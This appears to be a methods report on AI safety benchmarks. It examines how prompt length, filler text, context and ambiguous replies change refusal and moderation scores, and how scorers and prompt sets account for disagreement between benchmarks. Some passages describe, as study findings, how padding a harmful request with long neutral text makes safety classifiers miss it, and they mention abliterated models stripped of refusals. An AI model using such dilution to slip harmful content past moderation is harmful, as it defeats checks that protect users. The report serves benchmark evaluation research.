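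A low score also doesn't prove that two benchmarks cover the same harms. Mansour and Heckel point out that their test works poorly when datasets draw on the same sources in different proportions, because identical texts then appear in more than one dataset. BeaverTails, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix share some sources, so a classifier might fail to tell them apart even if one contained far more prompts about a particular harm.

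## Does a longer or more complex prompt change the safety result by itself?

Prompt length could affect models' responses, and therefore a benchmark's safety scores, as well as the prompts' embeddings. Suppose models refuse WildGuardMix's long prompts less often than BeaverTails's short ones. Length might be the cause, but the long prompts also cover a different mix of harms, and many are jailbreaks. A correlation between length and score across different prompts combines all these effects.

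### Keeping the harmful request fixed

An experiment can separate length from the rest. The researcher takes a harmful request, surrounds it with different amounts of text, and compares the results. Let yᵢ(L) be 1 if the model responds safely to request i in a prompt of L words, and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of going from a short length S to a long length L, averaged over n requests, is

effect = (1/n) × Σ [yᵢ(L) − yᵢ(S)].

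The request's topic, wording and author are the same at both lengths, so they can't explain a difference in refusals. The average difference can still hide changes in individual verdicts that offset each other. If a model refuses 20 of 100 requests only in their short form and 8 others only in their long form, the refusal rate is 12 percentage points lower for the long form, although 28 verdicts changed.

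Added words always have some content, so an experiment on prompt length should test several kinds of filler at the same length. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this with LongSafety, a benchmark of open-ended tasks that involve long texts. They compared the same instructions with no added text, random words, irrelevant text and relevant text.

A fair comparison also needs the same scoring rule for short and long prompts, but LongSafety used different ones. A model needed two safe replies to pass with the long text, but only one to pass without it. If each reply independently has a 70% chance of being safe, the pass rate drops from 70% to 49% even if the added text has no effect.

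A longer or more complex prompt can itself change the safety result in at least four ways. Harmless text may dilute the harmful part, the model may fail to understand a long prompt, the added text may change what the request means, or the reply may be harder to judge.

### Harmful content diluted by other text

SafetyNIAH, short for "Safety Needle-in-a-Haystack", tests dilution. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) took items from 17 safety datasets, including HarmBench, BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0, and placed each one in Wikipedia text from which they had removed any passage flagged by a moderation model. The combined texts have between 256 and 32,768 words. The item comes at the start, the end or one of three points in between, and the filler is either random or on a related subject.

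Chen and colleagues tested moderation models, not chatbots, so their results concern detecting harm rather than refusing requests. The share of harmful items the models missed rose steeply with length. The average in the table below covers 13 models and uses the stricter setting for the two models that have more than one setting.

| Words in the text | Average | GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | WildGuard | NemotronGuardV2 |
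|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 24% | 16% | 14% | 36% |
| 1,024 | 36% | 18% | 24% | 53% |
| 4,096 | 55% | 19% | 86% | 83% |
| 16,384 | 67% | 21% | 98% | 78% |
| 32,768 | 75% | 31% | over 99% | 75% |

Some models declined far more than others. WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, went from being one of the best to missing almost everything. Part of that drop was a formatting failure, because about 40% of its outputs at the greatest length were unreadable and Chen and colleagues counted those as errors. NemotronGuardV2 did slightly better at 32,768 words than at 4,096, although the paper describes the decline as steady for every model.

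Errors on harmless items changed by little more than one point on average, but a small change doesn't always mean that a model can tell harmless items from harmful ones. ShieldGemma flagged nothing at the two greatest lengths in the table, so it made no errors on harmless items but missed every harmful one.

The models generally detected harm better at the start or end of a text than in the middle. For harmful prompts, the gap between the ends and the middle grew from 7 percentage points at 256 words to 31 at 16,384. The advantage of the end then shrank, with the models missing 45% of harmful prompts placed last at 16,384 words and 69% at 32,768. For harmful responses, the gap grew from almost nothing to 18 points over the same range, and the models detected them best at the start.

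SafetyNIAH doesn't quite follow the design described above, because each item appears at only one length. It therefore compares different samples from the same datasets. With about 1,100 harmful items at each length, chance differences between the samples should be a few points at most, far less than the 51-point rise in the average.

#### Separating dilution from length

In most of SafetyNIAH, a longer text also contains a smaller proportion of harmful words. To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen and colleagues also repeated each harmful item until it filled the required length. The models' miss rate on these texts rose by 18 points (from 15% to 32%, rounded), compared with 51 points for the items surrounded by Wikipedia text. Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution matters more than length.

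That conclusion is probably right, but repetition makes 18 points an unreliable estimate of the effect of length. A 20-word request repeated to fill 32,768 words appears more than 1,600 times, which gives a model many chances to notice it and could hide some of the harm done by length. The repetition could also cause errors itself, since few real texts are so repetitive.

Splitting the long texts into short pieces also improved detection. The models checked each piece separately, and the whole text was flagged if any piece was unsafe. At 32,768 words, this raised the average F1 score of six models from 40 to 79 out of 100. The harmful words hadn't changed, but they made up more of what the model read at one time.

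The likely mechanism is *attention*, the process by which a language model decides how much weight to give each token it has read. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share of attention that goes to the relevant passage as

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ)).

Here s* is the passage's attention score and the sⱼ are the scores of everything else. Suppose e^(s*) is 100 and e^(sⱼ) is 0.01 for each token of neutral filler. Halving the passage's share would take 10,000 filler tokens, or a single competing passage with the same score. In the six moderation models that Chen and colleagues examined, attention to the harmful item fell by a factor of 3 to 5 between the shortest and longest texts.

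Liu tested small language models on a simpler task, finding a four-digit code in a long text. Neutral filler barely affected a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was right at least 96% of the time at lengths of up to about 32,000 tokens. When the filler consisted of similar sentences about other codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Sentences that gave a different code for the same thing caused most of the drop.

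Neutral text therefore hurt performance much more in SafetyNIAH than in Liu's test. This may be because Liu's question names the thing to find, whereas a moderation model has to notice harm of any kind. The miss rate in SafetyNIAH was also 2 to 4 points lower when the surrounding text was on a related subject, so related filler didn't seem to compete with the harmful items.

#### From long documents to benchmark prompts

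A typical prompt in WildGuardMix or Gretel's dataset has about 700 characters, or roughly 120 words. The shortest texts in SafetyNIAH are about twice as long. SafetyNIAH's results are relevant to the few very long prompts in some benchmarks, but they don't show what happens between 20 and 120 words, the range within which most prompts in the five-benchmark comparison differ. Length may still have a smaller effect at ordinary prompt lengths, since the average miss rate in SafetyNIAH was already 12 points higher at 1,024 words than at 256.

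### Models that lose track of the task

A model may also respond differently to a longer prompt because it can no longer follow its instructions. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding up to 200,000 tokens of filler to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which models use simulated tools to carry out harmful or harmless tasks. The harmless tasks serve as a control for competence, because if a model fails those too, the change isn't only in how safely it behaves.

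With random filler placed after the task, the four models changed in different ways:

- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without filler and almost 40% with 200,000 tokens. Its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%.
- Grok 4 Fast initially refused about 80% of harmful tasks. At 200,000 tokens that rate was about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or about half its initial level according to the results section. By then the model scored zero on harmless tasks.
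- DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 points on harmless tasks, and its refusals jumped only near the limit of what it could read.
- GPT-5 kept refusing most harmful tasks at every length tested, up to 150,000 tokens.

Judged by refusals alone, GPT-4.1-nano became safer and Grok 4 Fast more dangerous, but both also became much less competent. By the time Grok 4 Fast was refusing less often, it could complete only a few harmful tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals, so they question refusal rate as a measure of safety.

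The type and position of the filler also affected the results. GPT-4.1-nano did best on harmful tasks when the filler was fiction and worst when it was descriptions of other tasks. Its performance and Grok 4 Fast's declined more slowly when the filler came before the task. Hadeliya and colleagues used the easiest version of AgentHarm, which gives detailed instructions, and newer models have since replaced some of those they tested. The study is better evidence that the direction of the effect can vary between models than of how any current model behaves.

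#### Can length do harm without distracting text?

Researchers disagree about whether length itself makes models less competent. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports an experiment that hid the filler from the model's attention without changing the distance between the relevant passage and the question. Performance still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 hidden tokens, which the paper presents as evidence that length is harmful even without distraction.

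Liu repeated this experiment on multiple-choice exam questions and got a similar drop, but argues that hiding the text causes problems of its own. In the code-finding task, the Qwen model's accuracy was 46 points lower with about 32,000 tokens of hidden filler than with the same filler left visible. Hidden text leaves a long gap between the visible words, and models don't encounter such gaps in training.

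On the exam questions, the same model scored 59.1% without filler. When the input was extended to 4,096 tokens, it scored 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with hidden text and 36.0% with blank space. The apparent effect of length depends heavily on what the researcher adds. Similar tests on safety benchmarks should include ordinary visible text, because blank space and hidden text are poor substitutes for the stories and workplace details in real prompts.

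### Context that changes the request

Adding a story or workplace details can also change what a request means. When that happens, the harm differs between the short and long prompts even though the request is worded the same, so the experiment no longer isolates the effect of length.

In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) studied this effect on human judgement. For each of 450 requests that looked harmful, they wrote one context that made the request safe and another that made it unsafe. About 21 people judged each combination, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* listing. The context had a large and statistically significant influence on their answers. Models often disagreed with people, particularly commercial models in the safe contexts.

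Both contexts make a prompt longer, but they are meant to change the right answer in opposite directions. An analyst who averaged the results across both could find that extra text doesn't change the refusal rate, even if a model responded correctly to every context.

The two earlier prompts about an ex-wife's address have this problem, because the details in the long one reveal a harmful purpose. If a model refused only the long prompt, it could be responding correctly to that purpose rather than to the length. Researchers can check for this by having people rate the request with and without the added text. If the ratings change, the added text is part of what the benchmark measures.

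### Replies that are hard to judge

Finally, a prompt can affect the score by producing replies that are neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) examined this problem in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, using five test suites on 26 small language models of up to 4 billion parameters. Automated judges scored 715,312 responses from four of the suites (AirBench, SALAD-Bench, HarmBench and Simple Safety Tests). The fifth, BBQ, is a multiple-choice test of social bias and doesn't need a judge.

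Harmful responses scored 0, ambiguous ones 0.5 and safe ones 1. In a comparison of two judges on 16 of the models, GPT-4o classified 55% of responses as ambiguous on HarmBench but only 6% on Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short, openly unsafe prompts. The other judge, a Llama model, classified 47% and 3% as ambiguous.

On HarmBench, a response that neither does what the prompt asks nor explicitly refuses is counted as ambiguous and scores 0.5 for safety, even if it is nonsense. GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, averaged 0.56, with 1% of its responses harmful, 86% ambiguous and 13% safe. The newer Danube3.1 chat model averaged 0.36, with 47% harmful, 35% ambiguous and 18% safe. If ambiguous responses score 0, GPT-2 Small gets 0.13 and Danube3.1 gets 0.18, which reverses their order.

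Shaik and colleagues recalculated the rankings with ambiguous responses scored as 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, and again with those responses left out. With GPT-4o as judge, a model's best and worst ranks differed by an average of 7.4 places on HarmBench and 0.75 on Simple Safety Tests, so the HarmBench rankings depended a good deal on how the analyst treated ambiguous responses.

#### Is prompt complexity to blame?

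Shaik and colleagues link ambiguous verdicts to both complex prompts and poor replies, though the evidence about replies is stronger. They measured six properties of each prompt, including its length, and six of each reply, then correlated each property with the share of models that received an ambiguous verdict on that prompt.

The six strongest correlates of ambiguous verdicts that the paper reports are all properties of the reply. Ambiguous verdicts were more common when replies were longer, had less predictable wording or contained a higher proportion of content words. They were less common when replies used rarer vocabulary, were more coherent or stayed closer to the prompt. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives a coefficient for prompt length, so the paper doesn't establish whether prompt length is related to ambiguity, or how strongly.

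Comparing HarmBench with Simple Safety Tests can't show whether prompt length alone changes the safety result, because the two suites differ in other ways too. Their middle scores also don't mean quite the same thing, since Simple Safety Tests reserves 0.5 for responses that may be unsafe. Pooling the suites doesn't solve the problem, because SALAD-Bench supplies more than three-quarters of the judged prompts and its judge has no ambiguous category. Shaik and colleagues created one by setting two cut-offs on the judge's estimated probability of harm.

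Shaik and colleagues also compared their AirBench results with published ones for models of at least 7 billion parameters and found far fewer ambiguous responses from the larger models. But size isn't the only factor. Two of the small models have about 1.5 billion parameters and come from the same Qwen family, yet one had 10% ambiguous verdicts on HarmBench and the other had 92%. Across all 26 models, training to follow instructions was more strongly associated with less ambiguity (a correlation of −0.49) than size was (−0.27, not statistically significant).

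Running the fixed-request experiment on these suites would show whether longer prompts lead to more ambiguous verdicts, but not whether the longer prompt made the reply worse or only harder for the judge to assess. To find that out, a researcher could give the judge the same reply twice, once with the short prompt and once with the long one. Any consistent change in the verdict would then come from the judging.

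## Do the prompts or the scoring method explain more of the disagreement?

Two safety benchmarks can disagree about a model because they use different prompts or because they score its responses differently. The most direct evidence suggests that the scoring method accounts for slightly more of the disagreement, but the difference depends on which prompt sets and scorers a researcher includes.

### Crossing prompt sets with scorers

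Published scores can't settle the question, because each benchmark normally comes with its own scorer. Suppose benchmark A has a harsh scorer that counts any partial help as unsafe, while benchmark B has a mild one that counts only detailed instructions. This invented table shows the share of one model's responses that each scorer counts as unsafe:

| | Harsh scorer (A's own) | Mild scorer (B's own) |
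|---|---|---|
| Prompt set A | 40% | 10% |
| Prompt set B | 50% | 20% |

In the full table, the unsafe response rate is 10 percentage points higher for B's prompts than for A's under either scorer, and the harsh scorer adds 30 points for either prompt set. However, the published figures would be 40% for A and 20% for B, which would make A's prompts seem to draw out twice as much harm.

In real tables, the gap between prompt sets is rarely the same under both scorers. If the harsh scorer gave prompt set B 80% instead of 50%, B's prompts would be 40 points worse under one scorer and 10 points worse under the other. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, and it means no single number describes the effect of the prompts.

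Khan and Hadfield-Menell filled in a five-by-five table of this kind for each of 13 open models. Their benchmarks were HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions, which all take their harm categories from AI providers' usage policies. Four of the models were ordinary chat models, three were "abliterated" (modified to remove their tendency to refuse), and six were popular fine-tuned versions, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same response, so differences between scorers on one prompt set come from the scoring and not from variation in the model's answers.

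They then measured how much a model's unsafe rate varied when they changed either the scorer or the prompt set and kept the other fixed. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompt sets.

The most extreme case was ForbiddenQuestions. Its scorer, which uses an older language model, ChatGLM2-6B, to detect whether a response at least partly answers the prompt, counted 97% of responses to the benchmark's own prompts as unsafe. For the same prompts, the rate was about 45% under StrongREJECT's scorer, 35% under HarmEval's, 29% under HEx-PHI's and 12% under JailbreakBench's.

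The median of 0.155 probably excludes the ForbiddenQuestions scorer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of comparisons that depend on telling models apart, and any five rates that include both 0.97 and 0.12 have a standard deviation of at least 0.27. With that scorer included, the variation due to scorers would have exceeded the variation due to prompt sets by much more.

Scorers produced more variation than prompt sets for only 8 of the 13 models, and a one-sided test gave p = 0.05, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive rather than conclusive. Several of the models are modified versions of the same Llama and Qwen models, so the 13 are not independent cases. The gap between scorer and prompt-set variation was also narrower among the ordinary chat models.

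The standard deviation also includes differences in overall severity. A scorer that adds 30 points to every model's unsafe rate increases the spread but doesn't change which model looks safest. The top and bottom of the ranking were stable. Gemma-2 was among the three safest models in every combination that Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked, and two abliterated models were always among the four least safe. The middle of the ranking was much less stable, and one finance model's rank varied by nine places.

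#### Prompts that scorers disagree about

The prompts also influence how much the scorer matters. Unsafe rates varied most between scorers on HarmEval's prompts, with an average standard deviation of 0.197, compared with about 0.107 for StrongREJECT's and JailbreakBench's. HarmEval selected prompts that scored above 0.7 on Perspective API, an older toxicity classifier. Khan and Hadfield-Menell argue that this favoured toxic wording over requests with a clear-cut answer, so the responses were often borderline. StrongREJECT instead looked for prompts with specific, checkable answers. This explanation is plausible, but there are only five prompt sets, and they differ in many other ways.

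JailbreakBench's scorer gave the most consistent results across prompt sets, with a standard deviation of 0.056, while StrongREJECT's gave the least consistent, at 0.142. Khan and Hadfield-Menell credit JailbreakBench's strict requirement for specific harmful details. The low deviation may also be partly because the scorer flags few responses, since rates near zero can't vary much.

### What happens when researchers vary the scorer in other ways

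Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed each scorer's judge model, instructions, rubric and threshold together. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, changed only the instructions. Zhang wrote 12 versions with the same definition of harm and had one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, use each version to score the same responses from six models to HarmBench's 400 prompts. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version, while GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2.1 percentage points.

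Most of the instability came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the prompts. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points, while no other category's varied by more than 5.4. The rate for harassment didn't vary at all, because the judge found no harmful responses there under any version. A prompt set with many copyright requests will therefore look more sensitive to the scorer than one about harassment, even if both use the same scorer.

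Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divided up the uncertainty in an average safety score. Three judges assessed 141 responses to AILuminate prompts, with several versions of their instructions. The sources of uncertainty included:

- 43.8% from differences in the judges' overall severity;
- 20.8% from differences between items in the same hazard category;
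- 16.7% from judges disagreeing about particular items;
- 12.4% from new instructions affecting some judges differently from others.

New instructions had almost no effect on average (under 0.5%). This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang, who studied a single judge, because changes that push different judges in different directions can cancel out across a panel.

These percentages describe an average over 141 items and aren't a general measure of how much judges matter compared with prompts. Averaging over items reduces the uncertainty from individual items but not the uncertainty from a judge's overall severity, so the items' share would be larger in a test with fewer items.

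Even an accurate judge can shift a benchmark's score. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found that judges were right 96.5% of the time on average in a classification task. But the choice of judge model was the largest source of variation among the design choices they tested, changing leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points.

#### An experiment in which the prompts mattered more

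*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result, based on conversations in Norwegian. One language model, the auditor, wrote the user's messages from eight fixed scenarios. A second model replied, and a third judged the conversation. The researchers varied all three models and calculated each one's *partial eta-squared*, the share of variance it explains after setting aside what the other factors explain.

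The auditor's share of the disagreement was 0.28 and the judge's was 0.25, with overlapping margins of error, so neither was clearly larger. When the researchers added GPT-5 as an auditor and judge, the shares became 0.39 and 0.18. Gautam and colleagues argue that reliable judges mostly disagreed about the absolute level of safety, and that this disagreement largely cancels out when the same judge scores both models in a comparison. Changing the auditor, however, altered how the models compared with each other.

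The relative size of the two effects therefore depends on which prompt sets and scorers a researcher includes. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's scorers ranged from one that flags almost any answer to one that requires specific harmful detail. Five scorers with similar rubrics would have produced a smaller spread, perhaps smaller than the spread across prompt sets.

### Do benchmarks agree about the same harm?

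An overall unsafe rate can hide disagreement between benchmarks about particular harms. To look for this disagreement, Khan and Hadfield-Menell used the *multitrait-multimethod* test, which the psychologists Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959. The test measures several traits with several methods to see whether the results depend more on the trait or the method. Here the traits are kinds of harm, and the methods are benchmarks.

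For privacy, the test compares two average correlations. The first is between different benchmarks' rankings of the 13 models on privacy. The second is between the privacy ranking and the rankings on other harms within the same benchmark. If privacy scores really reflect privacy, the first average should be higher. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

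| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
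| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four of the ten categories pass, but by no more than 0.03. With only 13 models, differences that small are weak evidence either way, so fraud's pass and malware's failure mean little. The gaps in the last three categories are stronger evidence because they range from 0.33 to 0.40. The choice of benchmark affects a model's privacy rank much more than its fraud rank.

The high correlations in the rest of the table may be partly due to the choice of models. Abliterated models comply with most harmful requests of any kind, so including three of them raises the correlations between all categories.

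Matching the categories by name weakens the test, because a low correlation may then reflect a real difference between the tasks. One benchmark's privacy prompts might ask for help finding a person's address, while another's might ask how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Models could reasonably rank differently on the two.

The scorers probably contribute to the low figure too. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most and found many borderline cases, such as questions about how data breaches expose private information. Some scorers count any substantial explanation as unsafe, while others do so only if it includes usable steps.

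Desai and colleagues applied similar reasoning to a much larger collection of 53 models and, after exclusions, 48 safety and capability benchmarks. For the benchmarks on refusal, reasoning and comprehension, they recorded whether each pair of benchmarks shared a subject and whether it shared a score format (multiple choice, free text checked against a fixed answer, or free text judged by a language model). They then used regression to predict how closely each pair's rankings of the models agreed. A shared format predicted agreement more strongly (coefficient 0.275) than a shared subject did (0.138).

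That result supports the view that methods can matter more than topic, but it doesn't show the effect of scoring alone, because a multiple-choice question changes both what the model reads and how its answer is scored.

### Variance shared between models and benchmarks

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user, and excessive refusal. Each model answered directly and through three kinds of *scaffold*, a program that wraps a model in extra steps. The tests produced 60,112 scored responses.

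A *variance decomposition* estimates how much of the variation in results each factor accounts for. The benchmark accounted for 15.1%, the model for 1.5% and the scaffold for 0.5%. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for another 1.9%, meaning that some models did better on a particular benchmark than their overall performance and the benchmark's difficulty would predict. Most of the rest, 77.6% of the total, was variation between individual responses under the same conditions.

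Gringras put the interaction at 1.9% in one analysis and 58.8% in a second, but the two figures have different denominators. The first analysis used single safe-or-unsafe results, which vary a lot by chance. The second used the average for each combination of model, scaffold and benchmark, which removed most of that variation. The second analysis also seems to have left out the benchmarks' general difficulty, which was about eight times as large as the interaction in the first. The 58.8% is therefore better read as a share of the differences between models, and it suggests that those differences depend heavily on the benchmark.

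The second analysis belongs to *generalisability theory*, which asks whether the models' positions would hold up on other benchmarks and scaffolds. Its main result is a coefficient,

G = V / (V + E),

where V is the variance due to lasting differences between models and E is the error variance in their average scores. Gringras estimated V at 0.00069 and G at 0.251, which implies an E of about 0.0021. In standard deviations, the lasting differences between models come to about 2.6 percentage points and the error to about 4.5.

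With only five models in this analysis, the 95% confidence interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879. The data are compatible with a composite safety score that is anywhere from worthless to quite reliable.

Each benchmark has its own prompts and scoring rules, so neither analysis can separate the effects of prompts and scoring. A smaller experiment by Gringras comes closer because it kept the questions but removed the multiple-choice options. Measured safety rose by 19.6 points on the flattery benchmark and by 4.8 on the bias benchmark. Subject matter can't explain these increases, since it stayed the same. But a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of format from that of scoring.

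### What patterns of passes and failures reveal

The studies above mostly compare averages. *Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, starts from individual prompts. In a common version, the probability that a model responds safely to a prompt is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's position on a scale of safety, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is the prompt's *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. If θ is one unit above b, P is 88% when a is 2 and 62% when a is 0.5.

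Fitting this formula doesn't correct a biased scorer. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied it to six safety benchmarks and ranked the models in nearly the same order as their raw scores did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. It is more useful for finding out whether a set of prompts measures one thing or several.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied this question across eight benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They estimated θ for 134 models on each benchmark separately, then used *factor analysis* to find how few underlying scales could reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. One scale explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Some statistical criteria favoured two scales and others three, so the researchers conclude only that at least two are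 needed.

The three scales are called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a third set of harmful requests lie at one end of the strictness scale. OR-Bench-Hard, where models score higher for answering harmless requests that look harmful, lies at the other end. Averaging all four would partly cancel out what they measure.

The three groups also differ in the type of scorer they use. Language models judge all four benchmarks on the strictness scale. Both benchmarks on the contextual-harm scale, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, use string matching, which searches responses for set phrases. The two on the truthfulness scale use other automatic tools. AdvBench's blunt requests fit oddly in a group named for context, so a shared scoring method may be part of what links it to Health-ORSC. The scorer can't explain everything, because OR-Bench-Hard runs opposite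 to the other benchmarks with language-model judges, as its subject matter would predict. But each benchmark kept its own scorer, so the analysis can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the scoring method.

Factor analysis is also unreliable with few models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents using 18 models. In its rank-based analysis, the leading component accounted for 40.8% of the variance, but neither it nor any other component passed *parallel analysis*, a check that compares components with those found in random data of the same size.

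#### Prompt type against harm domain

The audit of HarmBench in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* is the most relevant of these studies to collection style, because it tested two ways of grouping the same prompts. One sorts them into three types: standard prompts make a direct request, contextual prompts place the request in a longer scenario, and copyright prompts ask for protected text. The other sorts them into seven harm domains, such as cybercrime and misinformation.

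The researchers took the results of 81 models on 398 prompts, hid a fifth of the results, and fitted item response models to the rest. One item response model had a separate scale for each prompt type, and another had one for each harm domain. The researchers then checked how well each predicted the hidden results using *log-loss*, a penalty that is larger when a model gives the actual result a lower probability.

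Grouping by harm domain predicted results slightly better than grouping by prompt type, with a log-loss of 0.255 compared with 0.258. Both groupings gave the actual result a probability of about 77% (geometric mean), compared with 72% for the best single-scale model. The difference of 0.003 between the groupings is smaller than the standard deviation across test splits (0.006). AIC and BIC, which penalise extra complexity, favoured the three prompt types over the seven domains.

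The near-tie is partly because the 100 copyright prompts form the same group in both schemes. The copyright prompts also differ from the rest, perhaps because reproducing a protected text depends on whether a model has memorised it. But prompt type still mattered without the copyright prompts. Separate scales for standard and contextual prompts predicted better than a single scale in all five splits, with an average log-loss of 0.278 compared with 0.293. The same two judges scored every response, so a change of scorer can't explain the improvement.

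### Why none of these designs isolates length

Replacing HarmEval's prompts with StrongREJECT's changes their length, wording and mix of harms at the same time. The spread of 0.099 that Khan and Hadfield-Menell found across prompt sets combines the effects of all these changes, so length alone could have had a larger effect or none. For example, if longer prompts lowered the unsafe rate while a more serious mix of harms raised it, the two effects could offset each other and leave a small spread.

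Statistical models of many systems have the same limitation because they use whatever prompts the benchmarks contain. HarmBench's contextual prompts come closest to a test of length because they add a scenario. However, the audit didn't keep the underlying requests fixed, so models may have responded differently because of the scenarios' length, their content or the requests themselves.

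## How can an analyst separate harm coverage from length and style?

Adjusting for prompt length can remove a real difference between two benchmarks as easily as a false one. An analyst can't tell from the adjusted figures which kind was removed, so the analyst also needs people to read some of the prompts.

### A gap that vanishes for two different reasons

Suppose benchmark A has 900 short prompts and 100 long ones, while benchmark B has 200 short and 800 long. In both benchmarks, 10% of the short prompts and 10% of the long prompts concern privacy. An automatic tool finds all of these, but it also wrongly labels 2% of the remaining short prompts and 20% of the remaining long ones as privacy, perhaps because long prompts often mention customers and their records.

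The tool then reports 10% + (2% × 90%) = 11.8% of short prompts as privacy, and 10% + (20% × 90%) = 28% of long ones. These rates are the same in both benchmarks, but the totals differ because B has more long prompts:

- A: (0.9 × 11.8%) + (0.1 × 28%) = 13.4%
- B: (0.2 × 11.8%) + (0.8 × 28%) = 24.8%

B appears to have almost twice A's share of privacy prompts, but the true share is 10% in both. The gap disappears when the analyst compares only prompts of similar length.

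Now suppose the tool makes no mistakes, and privacy accounts for 5% of the short prompts and 30% of the long ones in each benchmark. Privacy then makes up 7.5% of A and 25% of B. Comparing prompts of the same length again shows no gap, but this time that is misleading, because B's share of privacy prompts really is more than three times A's.

An analyst can't easily tell from the output whether the tool is faulty, because the faulty tool marks 28% of long prompts as privacy and the accurate one marks 30%. People could quickly find out by reading a random sample of 200 long prompts. They would find about 20 privacy prompts (10%) in the faulty-tool example and about 60 (30%) in the accurate-tool example, with a margin of error of 4 to 6 percentage points.

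To compare harm coverage, an analyst should report each benchmark's overall share under accurate labels, without adjusting for length. Someone who wants to know how much of B tests privacy needs the 25% figure, even if length accounts for all of the difference from A. Adjusting for length is still useful as a warning, because a gap that shrinks a lot means the labels need checking separately for short and long prompts.

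### Over-adjustment

In the accurate-tool example, length accounts for the entire difference between the benchmarks. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) describes the same situation in epidemiology. If an exposure affects an outcome only through one mediator, adjusting for that mediator makes the estimated effect exactly zero.

Smit and colleagues show that this kind of over-adjustment can exaggerate or reverse an effect, although epidemiologists often assume it can only shrink one. In their simulated data, education lowered the risk of breast cancer by reducing smoking but raised it by other routes. Overall, more educated women had a risk 2 percentage points higher, and adjusting for smoking increased the estimated difference to 13 points.

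A reversal can happen with benchmarks too. Suppose each benchmark has the same numbers of short and long prompts as before, but privacy makes up 10% of A's short prompts and 40% of its long ones, compared with 5% and 30% of B's. B then has a larger share of privacy prompts overall (25% against 13%), although A has the larger share at each length. The overall shares describe coverage, while the shares at each length describe what a prompt of that length is likely to be about, so the analyst should decide which of these to compare before adjusting anything.

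An analyst can also over-adjust by accident. Smit and colleagues point out that adjusting for a consequence of a mediator partly adjusts for the mediator. For instance, dropping every prompt that exceeds an encoder's token limit partly adjusts for length.

### Comparing prompts of similar length

*Stratification* means splitting the prompts into length bands and comparing the benchmarks within each band. To get one figure per benchmark, the analyst combines the bands, using the same weights for both benchmarks:

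adjusted share = Σ w(b) × s(b).

Here s(b) is the share of the benchmark's prompts in band b that the tool marks as privacy, and w(b) is the weight of that band. The weights add up to 1 and in effect give both benchmarks the same mix of lengths.

In the faulty-tool example, stratifying with equal weights gives 19.9% for both A and B. This removes the false gap, but both estimates are still about double the true share of 10%.

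Equal weights can also rely heavily on lengths that are rare in one of the benchmarks. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose weights that favour values common in both datasets. They wanted to explain why a prediction model makes more errors on new data, but the method works for other averages. If p(b) and q(b) are the shares of A's and B's prompts in band b, then

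w(b) is proportional to p(b) × q(b) / (p(b) + q(b)).

For A and B, short prompts get 65% of the weight and long prompts get 35%, so the faulty tool's adjusted share is 17.5% for both. The method also splits the original gap of 11.3 points into about 4 points from moving A to the common mix of lengths, about 7 from moving from the common mix to B's, and none from differences between prompts of the same length. That last part is also zero with the accurate tool, so the split shows how much of a gap is associated with length but not whether the gap is real.

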